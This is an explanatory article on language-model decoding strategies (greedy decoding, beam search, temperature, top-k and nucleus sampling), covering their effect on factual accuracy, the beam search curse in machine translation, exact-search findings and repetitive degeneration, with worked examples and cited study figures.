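# Decoding strategies and factual accuracy: what greedy search, beam search and sampling temperature make a language model say

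## How a decoder turns probabilities into text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. The probabilities are all that the model supplies. A separate procedure, the decoding strategy or decoder, uses them to pick one token, adds it to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model for the next round. (Some neural networks have a component of the same name, which is a different thing.)

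Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable one it finds. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after adjusting the probabilities. The best-known adjustment is temperature, a number that many AI services let users set. The same model can give different answers to the same question under different decoders, some true and some false.

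These methods use only the probabilities the model learned from training on text and don't look anything up. Researchers first studied how decoders affect the quality of machine translation, then the readability of long passages, and later factual accuracy, meaning whether the claims in the output are true.

### From scores to probabilities

Inside the model, every token in the vocabulary first gets a raw score, a logit. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describe how a function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the logits, token i gets

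p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results add up to 1, and no token ever gets exactly zero.

Take a model that has to continue the words "The bridge opened in". Suppose that it gives 1932 a probability of 0.40, 1931 a probability of 0.25, 1933 0.15 and 1930 0.10. The remaining 0.10 lies on a hundred odd tokens, at 0.001 each, most of which would make a strange sentence. (The numbers are invented, and each year counts as one token.)

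The probability of a whole text follows from the product rule. For a text of n tokens,

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Even good texts therefore have tiny probabilities: a hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.00003. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking.

The rule also means that each choice affects all later probabilities. Once the decoder has chosen 1932, the model computes them as if 1932 were part of the given facts. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a biography in which the decoder outputs "doctor" for someone who was a lawyer. The following sentences may then describe a consistent medical career.

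### Greedy decoding and beam search

At step t, greedy decoding picks the token

xₜ = argmaxᵥ P(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where argmax stands for the token v with the highest probability. For the bridge prompt this is 1932, however often someone asks. Jurafsky and Martin describe the choice as locally optimal, which means that it is the best one at that step, whether or not it turns out well later.

A two-step tree shows how it can go wrong. The first token is A or B, and the second depends on the first.

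| First token | Second token | Whole text |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | A1 (0.55) | 0.33 |
| A (0.6) | A2 (0.45) | 0.27 |
| B (0.4) | B1 (0.9) | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | B2 (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding chooses A, then A1, producing a text with probability 0.33. The most probable text is B followed by B1, at 0.36, but greedy decoding cannot produce it because B was less probable than A at the first step. *Beam Search*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses a similar example to show that choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely sequence.

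The most probable complete text is called the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") output. In principle, a program could find it by scoring every possible text, but there are far too many. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) calculate in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe.

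Beam search is a compromise. It carries a fixed number n of partial texts, the beam, and in the version that Stahlberg and Byrne write out it runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty continuation, whose log-probability is 0.
2. Extend every text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, adding the new token's log-probability to the running score. Texts that already end in the end-of-text token stay as they are.
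3. Keep the n texts with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Stop if the best text in the beam has ended. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Beam search with n = 1 is greedy decoding. With n = 2, the beam in the tree holds both A and B after the first step, so the second step scores all four texts and B–B1 scores highest. A wider beam is more likely to find the highest-scoring text, but it can still miss it, because the search never returns to a text whose opening has dropped out of the beam.

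Beam search does well in tasks such as translation, where the input fixes most of what the output should contain, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as largely abandoned in conversational and creative systems. Greedy decoding has remained more popular, partly because it takes little compute and gives repeatable results. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) calls it widely used and points to Google's technical report on its Gemini models as an example. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding produces generic, repetitive text and that practitioners therefore don't use it with large language models, but the second claim seems too strong.

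The most probable text may also not be the text we should want. Welleck and colleagues give the textbook example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but it will almost never occur. Typical sequences have a near-even mix of heads and tails, and they have a high probability only as a group.

The more probable text can make the less probable claim, because a language usually has several ways to word one claim. Suppose A1 and A2 in the tree are two wordings of the same claim, with a total probability of 0.6, and B1 is a different claim, with a probability of 0.36. Beam search finds B1, which is the more probable text but the less probable claim. Greedy decoding is worse at finding probable text, but here it reaches the more probable claim by luck.

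### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Plain sampling draws each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. For example, it gives the bridge's opening year as 1932 in 40% of draws and as 1931 in 25%. It picks one of the odd tokens in one draw out of ten. These odd choices add up over a long text, so the common methods all lower the probability of unlikely tokens or exclude them.

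Temperature does this by rescaling. The decoder divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. In the bridge example, 1932 is 1.6 times as probable as 1931 at first. At T = 0.5 the decoder squares that ratio, to 2.56, and the probability of 1932 rises from 0.40 to about 0.63. At T = 0.1 it is about 0.99. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At T = 2 the hundred odd tokens together account for 63% of the draws. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so "temperature 0" in practice means greedy decoding.

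A decoder applies temperature to one token at a time, so lowering it can make the most probable text less likely. In the tree, B–B1 is the most probable text at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of A–A1 rises to 0.41 and that of B–B1 falls to 0.30, because the lower temperature favours A at the first step without taking into account how likely B1 is to follow B. Lowering the temperature therefore moves the output towards the greedy text, which may not be the most probable one.

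Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, divides their probabilities by their sum, and draws from the result. With k = 4 the decoder keeps only the four years. With k = 50 it also keeps 46 of the odd tokens, which together come up in about 5% of draws. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a fixed k doesn't suit every step, because the number of reasonable continuations varies from hundreds after some words to only one or two after others.

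Their own proposal was nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling. The decoder chooses a threshold p and keeps the smallest set of tokens V⁽ᵖ⁾ for which

Σ P(x | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ≥ p, summed over the tokens x in V⁽ᵖ⁾

Top-p sampling then rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps and draws one, as in top-k sampling. It keeps more tokens when the distribution is flat and fewer when it is peaked. In the bridge example, p = 0.9 keeps the four years, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.90, and the probability of 1932 becomes 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44.

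| Decoder | 1932 | 1931 | 1933 | 1930 | Odd tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.039 | below 0.001 |
| T = 2 | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.633 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0 |

The output is sensitive to these settings. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives a range of 0.9 to 0.95 for p, and at 0.95 the nucleus in this example would already include fifty of the odd tokens. There is little theory to guide the choice. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, people usually find a temperature for each application by trial and error.

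### When the most probable year is wrong

Suppose the bridge actually opened in 1931. Greedy decoding is then always wrong, while plain sampling is right in 25% of draws and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 in 28%.

Nucleus sampling raises the chance of the true year only slightly. Cutting off the nonsensical tokens frees 10% of the probability, which the decoder shares among the four years in proportion to their original probabilities. The true year goes from 0.25 to 0.278, and the three false years together go from 0.65 to 0.722, so the odds of the true year against the false ones don't change. The output may still look more trustworthy to the user because the nonsense is gone.

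Sampling does better here only because the model's first choice in this example is false. If the true year were 1932, greedy decoding would always be right, while nucleus sampling would give a false year more than half the time. Over many questions, the result depends on how often the top answer is true. Suppose a model's probabilities match real frequencies, so that answers with a probability of 0.40 are true 40% of the time. Over many questions like the bridge example, greedy decoding would be right 40% of the time, sampling at T = 0.5 33%, nucleus sampling 28% and plain sampling about 26%. For a single answer to a short question, then, taking the most probable token is more likely to give a true answer, even though it always fails when the model's first choice is wrong.

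Real models fall short of that ideal. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) cite several reports that training a raw model to be an assistant makes its probabilities a poorer guide to how often it is right.

Sampling a model's answer several times may not produce the correct one even once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes three attempts to get the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, from the model DeepSeek-V3. The prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. The model answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

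### Fluency and accuracy

"The bridge opened in 1933" is fluent, meaning that it reads smoothly and grammatically, whether or not it is true. Fluency is therefore a poor sign of accuracy. Text can also be accurate but read badly, as when a decoder repeats a sentence with the correct year twenty times. Holtzman and colleagues use the word "degeneration" for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetition because of how the decoder chose it.

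Another property of a decoder's output is how closely it resembles human writing. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, describe the aim of the whole field as text that is "indistinguishable from human-written text". By that standard, a decoder should reproduce the variety of what people write, including false dates. In the bridge example, a decoder that gave 1933 in 15% of its answers might match human authors quite closely.

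Faithfulness means agreement with a document the user supplied. If someone asks for a summary of an old newspaper article that wrongly dates the opening to 1933, a faithful summary repeats the error, and correcting the date to 1931 would make the summary accurate but unfaithful. Studies of summarisation often measure faithfulness, while studies of question answering often measure accuracy, so a result for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

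If the bridge never existed, any year the model gives is fabricated. Truncation can do some harm here. Suppose one of the hundred unlikely tokens is "an", which could have started "an unknown year". At a probability of 0.001, it falls outside the nucleus, so the decoder discards, along with the junk, the one continuation that doesn't make up a year.

A decoder has no setting for any of these properties, but it behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, which is its implied objective. Welleck and colleagues start from the user's measure of what makes an output acceptable. Usually nobody knows how to write that measure down, so the decoder uses a substitute. For greedy decoding and beam search, the substitute is the model's own probability. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* that greedy decoding, temperature sampling, top-k and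 nucleus sampling are all exact solutions of one optimisation problem, with different penalties and constraints. Temperature sampling, for instance, balances a high expected score against a wide spread of choices, and T sets how much weight the spread gets. An engineer who sets T to 0.7 because the replies read better has chosen that balance, probably without having it in mind. The objective favours true continuations only so far as they have higher scores.

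### Sampling error and model error

False claims can arise in two ways that call for different remedies. In a sampling error, the model ranks the true claim first but the decoder draws a false one. In a model error, the decoder emits a false claim that the model ranked first. Suppose a model ranks 1932 as the most likely year that a bridge opened. If the bridge did open in 1932 and the decoder emits 1931, that is a sampling error. If it opened in 1931 and the decoder emits 1932, that is a model error. The two can also mix. If the bridge opened in 1931 and the decoder draws 1933, a lower temperature would mostly replace 1933 with 1932, which is also wrong.

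Lowering the temperature reduces sampling errors but makes model errors more frequent. If the true year is 1931 but the model's first choice is 1932, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 raises the share of answers that give 1932 from 40% to 63%. *Hallucinations in LLMs* lists greedy search, beam search and low-temperature sampling among the causes of false output, on the grounds that they reinforce whatever the model finds probable. That applies when the model's first choice is false, but the same methods help prevent errors when it is correct.

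The two kinds are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest, because the definitions are about claims and a decoder works only with tokens. Yeom and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model splits that answer's probability among several opening tokens, including "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115), for a total of 0.501 by the paper's count. A false answer starts with "Mos", which has a probability of 0.312. Greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, picks "Mos" and gives the false answer, although the model assigned more total probability to the correct one.

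They looked for such cases in nine openly available Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, that had been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, tokens that could begin the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 at the first position, and this share rose with model size. These figures probably overstate how often the model could have given the correct answer. In about four fifths of the cases, the first token fit the correct answer and the error came later, as when "Adam" led to Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. The probability of "Adam" covers every name that starts with it, so it is weak evidence that the model favored Adam Smith. The remaining cases, where the first token was wrong, made up 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers. In the larger models, these errors seldom occurred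 because the correct answer's probability was split among several spellings. Most of that probability was on a single spelling and the wrong token had a higher one, which makes it a model error.

Translation researchers have an older pair of terms that is easy to confuse with this one. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) says a search error occurs when the decoder fails to find the translation with the highest score, and a model error occurs when the model gives a higher probability to a worse translation. Greedy decoding makes a search error in the two-step tree when it returns A–A1. Plain sampling doesn't look for the highest score, so its mistakes are of another kind. A search error does no harm if the text the decoder missed was worse than the one it returned.

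## Beam search and the search for the most probable output, to 2019

Before neural networks became standard, machine translation programs worked mainly from counts of how words and phrases in one language matched those in another. These statistical systems also used beam search. According to *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017), a wider beam found translations with higher model scores, and these were usually better translations too, although the gains shrank as the beam grew. Researchers expected the same of neural machine translation, which does the whole job with one large network. If the model gives good translations a high probability, a search that finds more probable translations should find better ones.

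Freitag and Al-Onaizan (2017), in *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation*, write that a larger beam can improve translations up to a saturation point, after which it makes no further difference. Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, asked whether better search was worth the effort. They had one system score the 50 best candidates that another system had found. If it scored any of these above its own output, its search had missed a higher-scoring translation. This happened in only 2.5% of cases for German telephone conversations translated into English, and they concluded that the search was good enough and that the models needed improvement.

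They couldn't check this against the true most probable translation, because exact search seemed infeasible. There are far too many possible translations to score one by one, and *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and Honda, 2023) cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. When two partial translations were certain to score the same from some point on, statistical systems could drop the worse one. *Neural Machine Translation* explains that this doesn't work for neural models, because each token's probability depends on the entire text before it.

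### Why short outputs win

Each new token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so longer texts tend to be less probable. For example, a good translation of thirty tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.00002. If the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.0001 at the first step, the empty translation is more than four times as probable as the good one.

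Engineers noticed early that neural systems produced translations that were too short, and they changed the score to compensate. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, list three common corrections. Here s is the log-probability of the translation and m is its length:

- Length normalisation: s / m
- The formula in Google's system: s divided by (5 + m)^α / (5 + 1)^α
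- Word reward: s + γm

The first correction gives the average log-probability per token. In the example, the thirty-token translation has a log-probability of −10.7, or −0.36 per token, while the empty one has −9.2 for its single end token, so the good translation now scores much higher. In Google's formula, a setting α controls the strength of the correction, and α = 0 turns it off. The word reward adds a fixed bonus γ for every word, and in the example a bonus of a little over 0.05 is enough to put the good translation ahead.

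Murray and Chiang trace the problem to how these models build a text one token at a time. After any opening, the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to 1, so if the model gives an opening too much probability, later tokens cannot correct the error. They illustrate this with a simple word-by-word model that translates the French *un hélicoptère*. The opening "a" can lead to "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", while "an" can lead only to "autogyro". If "a" has a probability of 0.6, split evenly among its three continuations, and "an" has 0.4, then "an autogyro" is the most probable translation at 0.4, against 0.2 for each of the others. Greedy decoding avoids the mistake because it drops "an" at the first step.

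The end-of-text token is the extreme case, because nothing can follow it. In a real example from the paper, the sentence to translate was about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. The empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, which is a probability of about 0.00004, and the correct translation's probability had fallen below that by the third step. The end token ranked only 622nd at the first step, so a narrow beam would have dropped the empty translation immediately, while a beam of 1,000 would have kept it.

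### Wider beams, worse translations

The usual measure of quality in these studies is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. It measures similarity of wording, so it's only a rough guide to whether the meaning is right.

In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz and colleagues (2017) found that a well-tuned beam search gained more than one BLEU point over greedy decoding, but that very large beams did worse. Koehn and Knowles varied the beam size for eight language pairs, using systems from the University of Edinburgh. In almost every case, quality rose to a peak and then fell as the beam grew. The best beam size was 4 for Czech to English and around 30 for English to Romanian. Length normalisation raised the best score for five of the eight pairs and moved the best beam size to between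 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still dropped beyond that. Koehn and Knowles identified shorter translations as the main cause of the drop.

*Neural Machine Translation* reports that translation quality peaks at a beam of 10 for a Transformer, a newer type of network, translating English into German. As the beam widens further, the search finds more probable translations, but they get shorter and worse. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) gave this pattern its popular name in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*.

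Murray and Chiang tested much wider beams for Russian-to-English translation. Lengths in the table are ratios of output length to human translation length.

| Beam size | BLEU, uncorrected | Length, uncorrected | BLEU, word reward | Length, word reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.5 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 26.5 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 | 26.5 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.7 | 1.02 |

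With a beam of 1,000 and no correction, 37.3% of the translations were empty.

A translation that is only slightly too short can do more harm, because the reader may not notice the omission. *Neural Machine Translation* gives the example "Her husband is a former Tory councillor." The greedy German translation includes the party. A wide beam finds a more probable sentence that is fluent and contains nothing false, but it ends after "Stadtrat" (councillor) and omits the party.

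Copying is another cause, besides length. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that the model sometimes copied the source sentence, which it had learned to do from training data where the "translation" was sometimes just the original. From English to French, the share of copies rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam of 20. Adding more copies to the training data of an English–German system reduced translation quality much more with large beams than with small ones.

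### An exact search

Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to compute the most probable translation for an entire test set. Their method relies on the fact that adding a token can only lower the probability of a text:

1. Run beam search and record the log-probability of its output. This is the bound.
2. Extend one partial translation as far as possible before trying the next (depth-first search), testing the end-of-text token first at every step.
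3. Abandon any partial translation that falls below the bound, since no continuation can bring it back up.
4. If a finished translation beats the bound, its log-probability becomes the new bound.
5. When nothing is left to try, the best translation found so far is the most probable one.

The two-step tree from the previous section shows how this saves work. Greedy decoding returns A–A1, whose probability of 0.33 can serve as the bound. The search drops A–A2 because its probability, 0.27, is below the bound. B is above the bound at 0.4, so the search extends it and finds B–B1 at 0.36. This becomes the new bound. B–B2 falls below it, so the search ends. In a real system, each abandoned opening rules out a huge number of translations, but the method is still too slow for everyday use.

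They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test from 2015 (WMT15), using a Transformer.

| Decoder | BLEU | Length against reference | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens. Beam search found none of these empty translations. At the first step, the empty translation competes with the openings of longer ones, whose scores don't yet include the rest of their tokens, so it drops out of the beam. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still left search errors in 53.6% of the sentences.

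This contradicts the earlier finding of few search errors. The test by Niehues and colleagues could detect a search error only if the missed translation was among another system's 50 candidates. Those candidates also came from beam search, which would usually have dropped the empty translation.

Stahlberg and Byrne also tested two other types of network, for which 47.7% and 41.2% of the most probable translations were empty. Both had fewer empty outputs than the first Transformer, although they translated slightly worse with beam search. A larger, highly tuned Transformer translated best of all, and 25.8% of its most probable translations were empty.

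They then ruled out the empty translation by requiring every output to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence. Many of the outputs were then 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source. The bias therefore favours short translations in general, and banning the empty one mostly leads to other translations that are too short. This test covered 73% of the sentences, because exact search takes much longer with a minimum length and they gave up on any sentence that took more than a day.

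Another test, on 48% of the sentences, fixed the exact length of the translation. When exact search had to match the length of the beam search output, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU, even though exact search found translations that were at least as probable. When it had to match the length of the human translation, which a real system wouldn't know, exact search scored 37.9.

Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that these models need "just the right amount of beam search errors". Greedy decoding makes too many, exact search makes none but produces useless translations, and a beam of about 10 does best. They call this highly unsatisfactory because the decoder works well only when it fails at its intended task. Later researchers studied why these errors help. The probability of a translation was a poor measure of whether it conveyed the source's content, and an empty output, though free of false claims,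 conveys none of it.

### Can the problem be fixed?

Murray and Chiang had argued a year earlier that the fall in quality and the short outputs are the same problem, so correcting the length solves both. Their table mostly supports this. With a word reward, quality stayed flat up to a beam of 150 and fell by less than one point at 1,000. They raised the reward, γ, when the outputs were shorter than the human translations and lowered it when they were longer.

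Stahlberg and Byrne object that such corrections have no basis in probability theory and often work only for one beam size. The word reward does need retuning, as the best γ fell from 0.716 at a beam size of 10 to 0.562 at 1,000. But length normalisation has nothing to tune, and in the same experiment it also lost little quality as the beam grew, falling from 26.2 BLEU to 25.3.

They also tested exact search with length normalisation. This fixed the short outputs and scored 36.4 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. They take the gap as a sign that the model has a deeper fault. A difference of 0.6 points seems weak evidence for that, especially since normalisation also lowered beam search's score, to 36.3. The comparison between the two normalised searches is more informative. Even with the length corrected, finding the best-scoring translation improved on beam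 search by only 0.1 BLEU.

Results also depend on when the search stops. Yang, Huang and Ma gained 0.9 BLEU points over ordinary length normalisation by changing only the stopping rule. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, point out that popular software libraries set aside finished texts and stop once the number of them equals the beam size. The version described in many papers keeps finished texts in the beam, where better ones can still replace them. The two versions did about equally well in translation, but the one described in papers was clearly worse at summarising news and sometimes did worse than greedy decoding. Studies of "beam search" may therefore be testing different algorithms.

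Another reply is that the model's probabilities are wrong and that training should correct them. *Neural Machine Translation* cites Aviral Kumar and Sunita Sarawagi, who showed that translation models are often poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities don't match real frequencies, and that this can cause short outputs. People almost never translate a sentence as nothing, so a probability of 0.0001 is far too high for an empty translation. If the model gave it one in a million, the thirty-token translation at 0.00002 would be more probable. But a fifty-token translation at 0.7 per token has a probability of about 0.00000002, which is still lower than that of the empty one. Better calibration should help, but it would have to be very precise for long sentences.

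Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, found that training strongly affected how often the most probable translation was empty. In their standard English–German Transformer, it was empty for 64.7% of sentences. One cause was label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to leave a little probability on every wrong token, including an end token that comes too early. Without label smoothing, the share fell to 34.9%. When they instead added machine translations of the training sentences to the training data, it fell to 0.9%.

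Yan and colleagues warn that an empty-output rate near zero doesn't mean the model has almost no errors left. They extended exact search to find the ten most probable translations of each sentence, then checked whether the better ones ranked higher. For standard Transformers, the ranking was about as good as chance. The models ranked translations drawn at random more accurately, which suggests that their probabilities roughly separate good translations from bad ones, but not among the most probable. The retrained model produced fewer empty outputs, and its top ten translations were also much better on average. Empty translations are therefore partly a product of training choices, but removing them doesn't make the most probable translation the best one.

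Searching more thoroughly for probable output can still improve BLEU scores. Jinnai and colleagues built a search that looks a few tokens ahead before choosing what to keep, which puts it between beam search and exact search. Looking two tokens ahead gave the best scores overall, and looking three ahead gave a smaller gain. They tested only 100 sentences for each language pair, and with a beam of 5, looking two tokens ahead took 54 seconds per sentence instead of 2.

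### Large language models

Results on newer models are mixed. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested a large language model after training it on 100,000 pairs of German and English sentences. Wider beams raised its BLEU score, with no sign of the beam search curse, but barely changed its score on COMET, which uses a neural network to compare meaning. The translations came closer to the human wording without becoming noticeably more faithful. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that widening the beam to 7 helped about half of the languages it covered.

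Other studies found that wider beams made models produce more text in the wrong language, a problem similar to the copied sentences of 2018. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that as the beam grew, multilingual translation systems produced more output in the wrong language and BLEU fell sharply. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) reports something similar for Command R, a general-purpose model from Cohere, when a prompt in one language asked for an answer in another. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the model's average score for using the right language fell from 73.9 with greedy decoding to 65.6 with a beam of 10. Beam search at its best setting still scored higher than nucleus sampling.

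Searches with a beam of 7 or 10 can't show whether a large language model's most probable answer is good. Stahlberg and Byrne's translation model also seemed to work well at a beam of 10, where it produced no empty outputs.

Newer evidence indicates that searching for probable text may not help with reasoning problems at any beam width. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with three models of 7 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subject areas. They scored the candidates either by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to the model per token, or with a process reward model, a separate network that grades the steps of a solution. With perplexity, no wider beam did better than a width of 1.

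They attribute this to noise in the scores. A program that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high by luck, and this gets worse with more candidates. They calculate that the widest useful beam grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the advantage in quality of correct reasoning over incorrect reasoning and σ is the noise in the score. The length bias in translation, by contrast, is systematic and pushes in the same direction for nearly every long sentence. With the process reward model, whose scores were less noisy, the same models and search algorithm gained from much wider beams.

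## Repetitive text and the invention of nucleus sampling, 2019

Searching for probable text failed in a different way when models wrote stories or news articles, which, unlike translations, have no source sentence to limit what the output can contain. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters, the opening of an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a beam of 32 produced text that attributed the discovery to researchers at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over. With a beam of 64 or more, the text ended right after the prompt, much like the empty translations described in the previous section.

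Plain sampling had the opposite fault. Too much randomness ruined its continuation, which was about "Bolivian Cavalleros", who live in a remote desert and say "Lunch, marge." Some randomness clearly helped, though, because OpenAI had used top-k sampling to produce a far more convincing article about the unicorns, published in February 2019.

### What the experiment measured

Holtzman and colleagues took openings of up to 40 tokens from web pages that GPT-2 had not seen in training. They generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoder and compared them with what people had written.

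Their main measure was perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 12 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text. "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" also counted how often a text ended in a loop, defined as a phrase of two or more tokens that occurs at least three times in a row. It measured variety with Self-BLEU, which uses the BLEU score from translation to compare each text with all the others from the same decoder. A low Self-BLEU means that the texts differ from one another.

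| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 |
| Beam search, 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.44 |
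| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.32 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy texts ended in a loop. Fewer of the beam search texts did, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to length, since wider beams produce shorter texts.

The machine text's perplexity of 1.48 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.68 per token, compared with about 0.08 for human text. People regularly choose words to which the model assigns a low probability.

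### How a loop feeds itself

A decoder that always prefers probable text gets into a loop as follows:

1. The decoder emits a phrase because each of its tokens was the most probable one.
2. The phrase is now part of the text on which the model bases its next probabilities. Real documents often reuse names and phrases, which is probably why the model now gives the same phrase a higher probability than before.
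3. When the opening of the phrase becomes the most probable continuation, the decoder emits the phrase again.
4. Two copies raise the probability of a third, and so on. Nothing in the procedure pushes the probability back down.

Holtzman and colleagues measured the second and fourth steps directly. They repeated phrases in the model's input and found that a phrase's probability rose with each repetition. This happened with the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whether long or short, and even phrases drawn at random.

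Plain sampling can break a repetitive loop. Suppose a looping sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The probability of sampling the whole sentence again is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the loop continues until each token has a probability of 0.99, that figure rises to 90%, so escape becomes less likely the longer the loop lasts. Greedy decoding never escapes, because the repeated token is always the most probable one.

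Holtzman and colleagues do not think these loops are search errors, because human text is much less probable per token than what beam search already produces, so a more thorough search would lead further away from it. They suggest that human text is not the most predictable text because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, larger models with the same training objective will not solve the problem. This is a conjecture, but when other researchers tested larger models five years later, decoders that maximise probability still did badly.

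### The unreliable tail

Plain sampling almost never loops, and its texts are more varied than human ones. Its weakness is the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. Suppose that 40,000 unsuitable tokens share a probability of 1%. Each one comes up once in four million draws, but the decoder picks one of them in every hundred draws. The chance of at least one bad token in a text of n tokens is

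1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Length in tokens | Chance of at least one bad token |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |

A text of 200 tokens would contain two bad tokens on average, and one bad token makes others more likely.

The results table supports this account. If the model's probabilities matched human writing exactly, sampled texts and human texts would have the same perplexity on average. Sampled texts had nearly twice the perplexity, so the model must give too much probability to tokens people would not write.

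*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) offers a reason why sampling sometimes produces implausible words. Training penalises a model very heavily for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears, so it is safest for the model to leave a little probability on every word. The paper describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of human text and a nearly uniform distribution that serves as a hedge. The nearly uniform part does no harm when the model scores existing text, but a sampler sometimes draws from it.

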